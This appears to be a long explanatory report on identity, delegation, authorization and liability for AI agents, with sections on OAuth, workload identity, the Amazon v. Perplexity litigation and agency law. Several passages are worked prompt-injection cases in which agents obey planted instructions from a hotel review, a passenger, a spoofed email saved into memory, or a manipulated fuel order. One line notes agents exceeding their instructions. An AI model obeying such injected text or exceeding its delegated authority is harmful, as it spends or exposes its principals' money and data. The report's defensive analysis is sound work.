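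RFC 8693 allows a server to issue a token with narrower permissions for the next service but leaves the decision to the server's policy. South lists the lack of clear mechanisms for narrowing scope among the risks of agents that create subagents. Some newer designs use cryptography to prevent later delegations from expanding the permissions. Zhou and Zhang point out that an AI model may still choose the scope. The cryptography then ensures that a subagent gets no more permissions than the agent delegating to it, but if the model chose too broad a scope at the start, the excess permissions can pass down the whole chain.

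The subset rule also doesn't cap the total across subagents. Suppose the travel agent calls one subagent to pay for the flight and another to pay for the hotel, and each receives a token with a $600 limit. Neither token exceeds Alice's limit, but together they allow $1,200 of spending. To prevent this, the system needs a shared budget for both payments and must check them one after the other. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could each be approved against the full $600. Bounded Agents' guarantee for combined actions assumes that the system admits requests one at a time.

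Revocation has a similar weakness. Suppose Alice cancels the travel agent's token at 12:07. RFC 8693 does not tie the payment token's validity to that of the token it came from. Jones and colleagues say that passing on a revocation may be desirable but depends on the implementation. Without such a link, the subagent can keep making payments until the payment token expires at 12:15. A short expiry limits the damage, but it suits a quick booking better than a task that runs for days or the standing delegation an agent needs to act while Alice is asleep.

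Revocation is more complicated when several people share an agent. If Alice and a colleague have both authorised the same payment subagent, cancelling Alice's grant should not cancel the colleague's. VERA, another system in the review, represents grants as a graph and maintains access to a shared agent as long as one independent path of authorisation remains valid.

Even instant revocation cannot resolve operations that have already started. Zhou and Zhang note that a subagent may continue after the agent above it changes its plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the hotel charges Alice's card but the confirmation is lost, the subagent may retry with a token that is still valid and cause a second charge.

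Engineers are trying to standardise more of this through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications provide building blocks such as the "act" claim but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token formats or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, make the narrower criticism that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking the path from one exchange to the next. Their six proposed profiles differ partly in how much of the path they disclose. A travel company, for example, might not want every hotel to learn which suppliers it uses. Both documents are drafts by individuals,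 not adopted standards.

### The case for replacing impersonation

South's October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation argues that agents should act under delegated authority instead of impersonating their users. Services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, which creates security risks and gaps in accountability. If Alice disputes a hotel charge, for example, no one can tell from a log that contains only her name whether she made the booking, her agent misread her, or someone hijacked the agent. The paper calls for explicit "on-behalf-of" processes in which an agent proves the scope of its authority and remains identifiable as distinct from the user.

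To do that, the service has to authenticate the agent's software and, separately, authenticate Alice and capture her intention to delegate particular permissions. Authenticated delegation, which South and co-authors proposed in a separate 2025 paper, takes this approach. Zhou and Zhang summarise such proposals as linking users, agents and permission scopes through identity protocols. They add that such records inform decisions, but the services still have to enforce the limits.

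South judges that OAuth already works well when an agent works within one organisation's systems while its user is present. It is weaker when agents cross between organisations, act after the user has left or serve several people at once. No widely used protocol supports an agent that takes requests from a team whose members have different permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way of connecting models to tools, lets an agent authenticate itself to an MCP server but doesn't cover the next step, in which the server authenticates itself to the final service, such as Salesforce or GitHub. Developers often write their own code for that step, and the identity of the agent or its user can get lost in the process.

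Delegation also takes more work than impersonation, because somebody has to define and approve each grant. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Approving broad access in advance would reduce the number of requests, but it conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Agents that operate a browser visually, by clicking buttons as a person would, bypass the controls that services build into their programming interfaces. Impersonation is much easier for a developer who wants an agent to work on every website right away.

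### When a valid token leads to the wrong act

Neither arrangement protects Alice from an agent that misuses authority it has. Suppose the travel agent reads hotel reviews, and one contains a hidden instruction to book the hotel's $590 suite. The agent obeys and calls the payment subagent. The token identifies Alice as the subject and the subagent as the actor, the price is under $600 and it is only 12:06, so the payment service accepts. Nobody has stolen or forged a credential. The review's author has no authority over Alice's money but has used the agent's authority to spend it.

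Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A program uses authority that one party gave it at the request of another, who could not have done the same thing directly. The payment subagent is also a confused deputy because it trusted the travel agent's request, even though it never read the review.

Zhou and Zhang describe the underlying difficulty as information that can "influence decisions without granting authority". An agent could not compare hotels unless what it read affected its choices. It can learn from a review that a room is noisy, and from a trusted directory which address belongs to the hotel, but neither source has the authority to approve a purchase. To keep influence separate from authority, a system must track where each piece of information came from and what that source is authorized to decide. Some research systems check the origin of sensitive values, such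 as a payee's account number, before they allow a tool call. These checks depend on accurate records of origin, and they would not help much if an attacker only changed which of two legitimate hotels the agent preferred.

An agent that acts under its own authority can be a particularly dangerous deputy. The airline's rebooking function can change any passenger's reservation. If a passenger persuades it to move somebody else off a full flight, the reservation system receives a request that the function is authorized to make. If the function had presented a delegation token with the passenger as its subject, the system could have checked whose reservation it was and refused. Delegation can therefore help block unauthorized changes as well as support the audit log, but it would not have caught the $590 suite, which was within the authority Alice gave.

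Delegation can also go wrong without an attacker. When Alice clicks "pay $540", she clearly consents to that payment, and her consent can be recorded. When she forwards an email thread and writes "sort this out", the agent has to work out from the thread how much authority she meant to give. South calls this ambiguity a main reason new authorization models are needed. The assistant with the overnight parcel had the same problem, but could rely on a shared understanding of what offices normally do.

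An agent can also exceed its authority through the plan it chooses, even if it completes the task. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records on the organisation's own machines or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it.

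Their review, which covers work up to late 2026, lists planning, context handling, failure recovery and benchmark design among the open challenges. They want evaluators to examine both what an agent did in a test and which unauthorised effects remained possible. For example, an agent that happened not to book the suite during a test may still hold a token that would have paid for it.

### Whether a user can authorise an agent that a service refuses

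OAuth delegation works only if the service accepts the token. An agent that works in Alice's browser under her login doesn't need the service to cooperate, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on whether her permission is enough without the service's.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate next. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon throughout, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products, and Perplexity declined to add the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. MediaPost's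 *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that Amazon, in its request for an injunction, alleged that Comet falsely presented its activity as coming from Google Chrome, which would mean that Amazon received only the user's identity and the name of the wrong browser.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). On her reading, a customer could not give Perplexity access that Amazon had refused.

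On appeal, Perplexity argued that it had never entered Amazon's computers. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the company compared itself to Apple, which does not access Amazon when somebody shops there using Safari. Perplexity also argued that Amazon had no evidence of lost sales, reduced traffic or dissatisfied customers from the eight months in which Comet had operated freely. Amazon replied that the Assistant was more than a passive browser feature. It argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed its navigation, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

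On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction against Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that "whoever" refers to persons. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reasoned that the user accessed Amazon, because the user's browser sent the requests. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

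With that reasoning, the appeals court avoided the question that Judge Chesney had answered. It held that Perplexity was not the one entering, so Perplexity needed no authorization under this law. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a service's refusal. The court limited its holding to the facts of the case and disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI". Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on an agent whose developer's servers contact a website directly. That distinction makes sense for a law against break-ins, but it means that two agents which look identical to the shopper could have different legal positions because of where their code runs.

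Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued in its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which powerful agents enter their systems. A software industry association supported Amazon and said the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

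The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service with users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, eleven days after the court turned it down, Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract rather than hacking law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

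Contract claims can be effective. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. hiQ won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit but later lost on LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. But a contract with customers puts the customers at risk. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, and whether Amazon could pursue them instead. He says people could incur liability by accident if every website's terms became an enforceable barrier, but he also notes that Amazon made its refusal clear and that website owners need a way to repel hostile traffic.

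In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to a 1 December report, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The ruling does not decide whether those claims will succeed. For now, a user's permission can protect the developer of a browser-based agent like Comet from liability under the federal hacking law, but it does not give the agent a right of access. Amazon may still block any agent it can recognise, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep impersonating their users.

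## What an agent's identity is bound to

Amazon can block only the agents it recognises, and a name in a request is weak evidence because any program can send any name. To recognise an agent reliably, a service needs a binding, which is a tie between the agent's identity and something else that someone can verify or look up. The word has three senses:

- A technical binding ties an agent's identifier to a cryptographic key or a running program. A hotel's computer can check it in a fraction of a second.
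- An organisational binding records a person or team as answerable for the agent. An auditor can look it up in a directory.
- A legal binding exists when an agent's act commits its principal, for example to pay for a room. If the parties disagree about it, a court decides, often long afterwards.

An agent can have a valid certificate, a person responsible for it or defined authority to act without having the others. For example, a supplier's travel product might hold a valid certificate even though nobody at the travel firm is responsible for the product and nobody has decided which contracts it may make.

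### Four levels of technical identity

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate four levels of identity and warn that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem.

| Level | What it identifies | What carries the identity | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained network, with its weights, architecture and training history | A model card or a hash of the weights | Until someone retrains the model |
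| Agent | A configured deployment, with its instructions, persona and tools | An agent card or a hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
| Workload | One running process, container or service | A short-lived certificate or token | Briefly, while the process runs |
| Delegated | What a person or organisation has authorised | An OAuth token | As long as the grant |

A model card is a published description of a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it is a disclosure, not a credential, so it cannot prove that the model in use is the one on the card. A hash is stronger evidence. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. But a hotel cannot compute the hash of a model's weights when they sit on another company's servers.

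The agent level covers most of what makes one deployment behave differently from another, and all of it can change. An attacker can inject new instructions, steal a credential or misuse a tool without touching the model, which is why Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level. They say it lasts for a session or task, which fits a booking agent better than a persona such as MJ Rathbun, whose character file stayed in use for much longer.

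Otsuka and colleagues concede that the delegated level differs in kind from the others. It records what an entity may do on someone's behalf, and it can be added to an identity at any other level.

### How a running program gets its identity

A workload is any running piece of software, and companies identified workloads long before they had AI agents. The most mature method is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard. An IETF working group called WIMSE is extending the same approach to more environments. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose using these standards for agents. For the airline's rebooking function, the process would go roughly as follows:

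1. The airline's engineers decide which program may hold the identifier "rebooking" within the airline's domain. They might specify its container image (the packaged software), the servers it runs on and the account it runs under.
2. The program starts and asks an identity service for a credential.
3. The service gathers evidence about the program from the operating system or cloud platform, so it doesn't have to take the program's word for what it is. For riskier work it can also ask for evidence from the hardware.
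4. If the evidence matches the engineers' rule, the service issues a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key and soon expires.
5. The program uses the private half of the key to prove to the reservation system that the credential is its own.
6. Before the credential expires, the service repeats the checks and issues a new one.

The program never needs a stored password, because its first credential depends on what it is and where it runs. A stolen credential is useless once it expires. Kasselman and colleagues contrast this with static API keys, strings that a program sends with each request, which usually last a long time and work for anyone who has them. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% give agents identities of their own.

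As Otsuka and colleagues point out, workload identity establishes which program is making a request, but not whether the request is sensible. The travel agent that obeyed a hidden instruction in a hotel review would have passed every identity check.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid the language model from accessing the agent's credentials, because an attacker could manipulate the model into disclosing them. The surrounding software has to hold them instead. Bu (2026), in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, a message to the WIMSE mailing list, adds that this software should be able to reject the model's requests independently. An airline could use such software to refuse any refund above a fixed amount, even if a passenger had got the model to request it.

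### Copies, upgrades and subagents

Suppose the airline runs two copies of its rebooking function to cope with a storm. The copies have the same identity at the model and agent levels, because their weights and instructions match. Whether they share an identity at the workload level depends on how the airline assigns identifiers. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, but leave the airline to decide whether the two copies are one agent or two. With SPIFFE, operators commonly give every copy of a service the same identifier but a different key.

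If a passenger's message hijacks one copy, withdrawing the shared identifier would stop both. The airline could stop only the hijacked copy if its logs recorded which key signed each request. Notes from an OAuth standards meeting (IETF, 2026) mention a proposal to keep an instance's identifier separate from that of its class. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a later discussion of OAuth client identifiers and says engineers have not always been precise about whether these refer to a piece of software or one running instance of it.

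A model upgrade is harder to detect. Suppose the supplier of the travel firm's product switches to a newer model overnight. The model's identity changes, but the system prompt and its hash do not. The workload identity probably stays the same too, because many agents call a model on another company's servers, where a change would not show up in checks on the agent's own program. Kasselman and colleagues draw the language model outside the workload, as something the agent contacts. The firm's delegation tokens also remain valid. The product might therefore rank hotels differently even though three of its four identities had not changed.

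Kasselman and colleagues allow a program's configuration to count as evidence of its identity, so an operator could add the model's version to the evidence that the identity service checks. The check would still depend on the model provider reporting the version accurately.

A subagent can share its parent's identity or have its own. If the payment subagent is a function inside the travel agent's process, the two share a workload identity. If it runs as a separate process, it can have its own identifier and key, and a delegation token can then name both agents. In practice, subagents often act with the credentials of the agent that started them. According to IETF notes of the July 2026 WIMSE meeting, engineer Karthik Rampalli said that every request then appears to the receiving service to come from the parent. His draft would record each delegation separately. Two listeners replied that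 existing methods could prevent credential sharing, for instance by requiring whoever presents a credential to prove possession of its key. That works between separate processes, but not between two functions that can both use the same key.

### Whether an agent is a workload

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues defines an agent as a workload that runs the usual loop of language model and tools. Like any other service, such an agent needs an identifier, a credential, and a way to authenticate itself and obtain permission. Standards already exist for each of these. Kasselman and colleagues work for Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI, Okta and other companies that build or sell identity systems, so they have practical experience but also an interest in reusing existing standards.

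In *Assembly Required*, co-author Lombardo says the field already has the standards it needs but hasn't put them together. He grants that agents carry different risks from ordinary services because they choose which tools to call while running, their tasks routinely cross between organisations, and their instances start and stop quickly. To support the workload approach, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs log in to their platforms with workload credentials instead of static keys. This shows the method works between a company's software and a supplier the company already has an account with, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work for an agent dealing with a hotel for the first time.

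Unmitigated Risk's blog post *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads* makes the opposing case. It compares an ordinary workload to a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, which moves bolts from one bin to one hole. Any other movement is an error. It compares an agent to a consultant whom a chief executive hires to improve efficiency. Her badge identifies her as the executive's proxy, and a guard may let her into the basement even though nobody listed it that morning. Similarly, an agent asked why a company can't issue security certificates might go from public logs to a supplier's chat channel and then to a three-year-old wiki page, and nobody could list those sources beforehand without having already solved most of the problem.

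Unmitigated Risk proposes an alternative based on how organisations control people, in which an agent has a goal, some prohibited areas, and rules for when to ask permission. The post concedes that workload identity suits short, well-defined tasks, which make up most of what agents do today, and that no deployed identity protocol fully supports the mixture of limits it recommends.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kasselman and colleagues use OAuth, rather than a workload credential alone, to determine what an agent may do, and they require access decisions to take the user's identity into account. Unmitigated Risk accepts checks on the running program as a lower layer. The gap is between the two layers. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to receive a "mission", usually in ordinary language, and to translate it into a list of permissions before it requests access.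 They leave the method of translation out of scope, though the case of the consultant in the basement shows that this step is difficult.

Yaron Sheffer, who supports the draft, describes a second weakness in a review that Bu quotes in full. Sheffer argues that workload identity fits agents that an organisation builds and runs itself better than those it buys or rents from suppliers, because the organisation may be unable to check a supplier's program or control its credentials. The airline could therefore adopt the method for its rebooking function more easily than the travel firm could for its supplier's product. Alice, who runs an agent on her own laptop, may have no identity service at all.

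Others in the working group doubted the definition. At the July meeting, according to the IETF notes, one participant said "I don't believe all Agents are workload" and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records co-chair Justin Richer asking what it means for an agent to look like a workload. The group has since adopted the July version (03) of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a working-group draft called draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

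The case for treating an agent as a workload is stronger when a service only has to identify the calling program, because an agent runs as a program and checks for identifying programs already exist. But treating it only as a workload would leave out the person it acts for, whose money it may be spending.

### A sponsor on the record

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's identity service that registers AI agents, binds an agent to an organisation by requiring whoever creates the agent's identity to name a sponsor, which can be a person or a group. The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. A separate role, the owner, covers technical work such as configuration and credentials. The head of bookings at the travel firm could therefore sponsor an agent without being able to reconfigure it.

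A sponsor need not be the agent's principal or its operator. In this example the travel firm is the principal, the supplier may be the operator, and the head of bookings is the sponsor, whom colleagues call when something goes wrong. Requiring a sponsor addresses the problem Mogull raised, that an agent may keep working after the employee who set it up has left. Microsoft's tools can notify a sponsor's manager that a replacement is needed, but someone still has to choose one who understands the agent.

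The record proves only that somebody entered a name. The named person may never check what the agent does, and a hotel that receives a booking from the agent normally has no access to the firm's directory. The record also omits agents that employees run without telling anyone, which Blycha and colleagues believe are now in use inside most organisations. It is useful in an investigation only if it is kept after the agent is retired. Sheffer asked for the WIMSE draft to specify how long an organisation should keep a retired agent's identifier, and in what registry.

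### China's split-knowledge binding

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that ties each agent to a verified person or organisation without telling the businesses that deal with the agent who that is. By contrast, the paper says, identity companies commonly treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. The Chinese state built the system and scheduled its public launch for the third quarter of 2026. The paper is best read as a statement of the design, because it predates the launch, reports no measurements, and some of its authors work for the State Information Center and the China Internet Network Information Center, which help to run the system.

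Each agent signs its actions with its own pair of cryptographic keys. The Ministry of Public Security verifies the user's identity once. The user then links each agent by registering its public key with the State Information Center, which knows the user only by a pseudonymous reference. Other services receive different references for the same user, so the center cannot use its reference to track the user there. A subagent can inherit its parent's link if both use the same MCP server.

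If Alice used the system, each party would know a different part.

| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Who she is and which agent is hers | Nothing relevant |
| Ministry of Public Security | Who Alice is | Which agent is hers |
| State Information Center | Which reference the agent belongs to | Who is behind the reference |
| Hotel | The agent's identifier, and that someone verified is behind it | Who that is |

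He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. If the agent defrauds the hotel, the hotel's records tie the fraudulent request to the agent's identifier. A legal authority can then compel the State Information Center to hand over the reference and, separately, compel the ministry to match it to Alice. Neither agency can link the identifier to Alice on its own, and the hotel cannot link them at all.

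Institutions and procedures keep the two parts separate. As He and colleagues acknowledge, no mathematical barrier would stop the state from joining them improperly once it had compelled both agencies. They argue that having to approach two agencies at least leaves a record at each. How much protection those records give depends on whether a court or another independent party ever examines them.

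They compare the design with two alternatives. In the European Union's digital wallet, users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal each time. In a cryptographic threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of a secret and have to combine them. They would choose among the three partly based on whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to the user, so a Chinese dissident and a shopper tired of data brokers could reasonably want different systems.

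### Whether identifying agents exposes their users

Flanagan, who writes about digital identity standards, doubts that services need to identify agents as often as engineers assume. A service may want to know who is liable for a mistake, offer the agent a more efficient way to book, or keep out malicious traffic, and these aims require different information. For example, a hotel could check that an agent is authorized to spend $540 without learning who authorized it.

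Flanagan worries most that agent identifiers could let different services connect a person's activities. Websites already track people, but an agent's requests can also reveal what someone is trying to do and under what limits. Flanagan contrasts knowing that a person visited several airline sites with knowing that they asked for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but it becomes easier for someone to assemble as engineers add fields for a user's intentions and for each step of a delegation.

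Split knowledge addresses part of this objection. A hotel can hold someone accountable without collecting their legal identity, so the hotel's database has no legal identity to leak or pass to a data broker. The Chinese design attempts something close to what Flanagan describes, where a service can identify software without identifying its user.

The anonymity that He and colleagues define prevents a business from connecting an agent's identifier to its legal principal, but not from connecting the agent's actions to one another. They acknowledge that within one service, the same identifier links all of an agent's verified calls over time. If Alice's agent also shows that identifier to an airline and a pharmacy, the service, the airline and the pharmacy could combine their records under a pseudonym, and any of them that knew her name could supply it. The airline would know it, because it needs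 a name for the ticket. Alice could register a separate agent for each service, but each would need its own linking step.

The design also doesn't limit what an agent tells a service about its task. If Alice's agent mentions her medical condition to find a suitable seat, the airline learns about the condition whichever identity system is used. To prevent this, the agent has to disclose less. Someone who mainly fears the government gets little protection from a system in which the government can join both parts.

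### When an agent's act commits its principal

Tracing an agent to a person doesn't establish that the person is bound by what it did. He et al. note that a trace might lead to a "straw principal", a real person who registered the agent but was not responsible for it. Even if the trace leads to the right person, a court still has to decide whether the agent's act was legally theirs.

For human agents, the Restatement recognises two main kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if someone else reasonably believes it has authority and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Suppose Alice tells a hotel that her human assistant handles all her bookings, but privately limits the assistant to $600. If the assistant books a room for $700,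 the assistant lacks actual authority, but Alice probably still owes the hotel, which had no way to know about the limit.

Apparent authority cannot come from the agent's claims alone, and this affects how much a credential proves in court. A delegation token might count as a signal from Alice because she approved the grant. A workload credential comes from whoever runs the program, which may be a company Alice has never dealt with directly. The principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it afterwards. If Alice learns of the $700 booking and decides to keep it, she is bound by it even though no credential has changed.

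These rules need some adjustment for software, because actual authority depends on what an agent reasonably believes, and courts have no settled way to determine that for a program.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, like the Restatement's commentary, treats a program as its user's instrument. The Uniform Law Commission completed the act in 1999 as a model law for American states, and every state except New York has enacted it. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic messages, without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. If Alice's agent and a hotel's agent agree on a room while everyone is asleep,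 the absence of a human doesn't prevent a contract.

Section 9 of the act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets a party prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A strong technical binding is therefore useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of some mistakes made when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering ten rooms on a site that offers no chance to correct the number. It gives Alice no comparable right if her own agent orders ten rooms, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but their commentary anticipated software that could act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

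In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's statements without making any finding about the chatbot's authority. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

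The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on its answer. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not hold that the chatbot had authority to change the fare policy. A small-claims tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, so citing the case as a general rule for AI agents overstates its reach.

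Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers cannot defend themselves by saying that agents are unpredictable. Published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions, so harm of that kind is foreseeable even if nobody could predict the particular act. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company supplying AI software to screen job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the supplier, not its software.

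An agent can have a valid technical binding and no legal authority. Suppose someone manipulates the airline's rebooking function into ordering 10,000 litres of jet fuel by email. The program is the one the airline deployed, its certificate is current and its signature is valid. But the airline never told it to buy fuel or suggested to any supplier that it could. A supplier who inspected the certificate would see that the order came from a program called "rebooking" and would have good reason to check with the airline before delivering the fuel.

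The reverse can happen without cryptography. Alice could telephone a small guesthouse and say that her booking program will write from a certain email address and that she will pay for whatever it reserves, up to $600. The program might have no certificate, sponsor or registered identity. When it reserves a $200 room, Alice owes the guesthouse $200. The guesthouse would have difficulty if she denied making the call, or if someone else had learned to send email from that address.

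## How long an agent lasts

Alice told the guesthouse that she would pay for whatever her program reserved, but she gave no end date. The program might run for two minutes and never again, while the guesthouse goes on honouring bookings from that email address for years. Even if the guesthouse knew whether the program was "ephemeral" or "persistent", it could not work out from that when to stop.

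In the 1990s, three Apple researchers made persistence a condition of being an agent. Persistence covers at least five things, each of which can end at a different time.

| What can last | What it is and when it ends | How it can outlast something else |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The running program, until it exits or somebody stops it | A travel firm's agent keeps looking for rooms for a conference that took place last week, so the process has outlasted the purpose |
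| Memory | Stored notes, conversations and character files, until somebody deletes them | Alice's agent shuts down at night and in the morning reloads a note that she dislikes ground-floor rooms |
| Credential | A password, key or token, until it expires or its issuer revokes it | The firm deletes a trial agent, but the agent's key still opens the reservation system |
| Identity | The name or identifier under which others recognise the agent and file its past acts, until the operator retires it | The airline's rebooking function gets a new key every hour and keeps the same identifier |
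| Purpose | The job somebody deployed the agent to do, until it is finished or nobody wants it any more | The airline retires the rebooking function and gives its work to a new agent with a new name |

The hardest end to notice is when an agent no longer has a purpose. A process that stops leaves a log entry and a token expires at a set time, but nothing changes in the software when an event such as a conference is over. This is one reason Microsoft requires agents to have sponsors. It warns that agents without an owner become "active but unmanaged". An agent that chooses its own next task may never reach an obvious end.

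### What a short credential limits

The credential's lifetime is the easiest of the five to shorten, because the issuer can set an earlier expiry time. Six agencies in five countries jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance tells organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, according to a passage quoted in Radiant Logic's *Five Eyes on Agentic AI*. Radiant Logic, which sells identity software, adds that most enterprises still rely on long-lived secrets.

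To see what is at stake, compare a key that works for 90 days with a token that works for 15 minutes:

(90 × 24 × 60) ÷ 15 = 8,640

A 90-day key is usable for 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. Someone who steals the key at a random moment in its life has an average of 45 days to use it, compared with seven and a half minutes for the token. This comparison assumes that the thief copies only the credential. A thief who controls the machine where the agent runs can wait for the next token, and an agent that works around the clock receives 8,640 of them in 90 days.

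Time is also only one of the factors that determine the loss. If a credential lasts for a time T and allows r payments per unit of time, each of at most v, then:

maximum loss = r × T × v

A 15-minute token that allows one $600 payment every second puts $540,000 at risk, while a 90-day key with a total budget of $600 puts only $600 at risk. A company that shortened its tokens' lifetimes but set no budget could therefore be worse off than one that kept long-lived keys and capped their total spending.

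A task that runs for days needs a longer-lived token. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such a token can remain valid after the reasons for issuing it no longer apply. The services that accept the token usually have no direct channel to its issuer. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets the issuer notify services as soon as it withdraws access, but only if they subscribe.

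Short-lived credentials do not correct errors in an agent's memory. Suppose Alice's agent restarts every hour with a new process and a new token, and loads a memory file containing her plans. At 9:00 it reads an email from somebody posing as her hotel and saves a note that the hotel now takes payment into a different bank account. By 10:00 that process has ended and its token has expired, but the next process loads the note and has a valid token to act on it. By 9:00 the next morning, 24 new processes have started with valid tokens and the same false note.

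Alice has no reason to revoke anything, because nobody has stolen a credential, and if she did revoke a token, the agent would get another within the hour. She has to find the note and delete it, or restore the file from a copy made before the email arrived. The travel agent that obeyed a hotel review would also have passed every identity check, but Alice's problem outlasts the session because the note stays in the agent's memory.

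### A standing delegation that cannot act

An agent that works while Alice is asleep cannot ask her to approve a new token each time. It needs a standing delegation, which is authority she grants in advance for actions she will not request one by one. A long-lived credential is the simplest way to provide this, but it has all the same exposure as the 90-day key.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a framework called AgentBound that divides this authority into two levels. The long-lived grant cannot act, and the grants that can act expire quickly. Suppose Alice wants her agent to check fares every morning for 90 days and book one if it falls below $300. The scheme would work as follows:

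1. Alice signs a standing delegation. It identifies the agent and sets the widest permissions it may ever have, how often it may run and a final expiry date. The agent cannot use this delegation to book anything.
2. At six each morning, AgentBound checks that the standing delegation is still in force.
3. It fetches the current version of Alice's "constitution", a signed file of rules about how the agent should behave and when it should ask her.
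4. It issues a task delegation for that morning's work, with permissions no wider than the standing delegation allows. The task delegation expires soon and contains a hash of the rules that AgentBound has just fetched.
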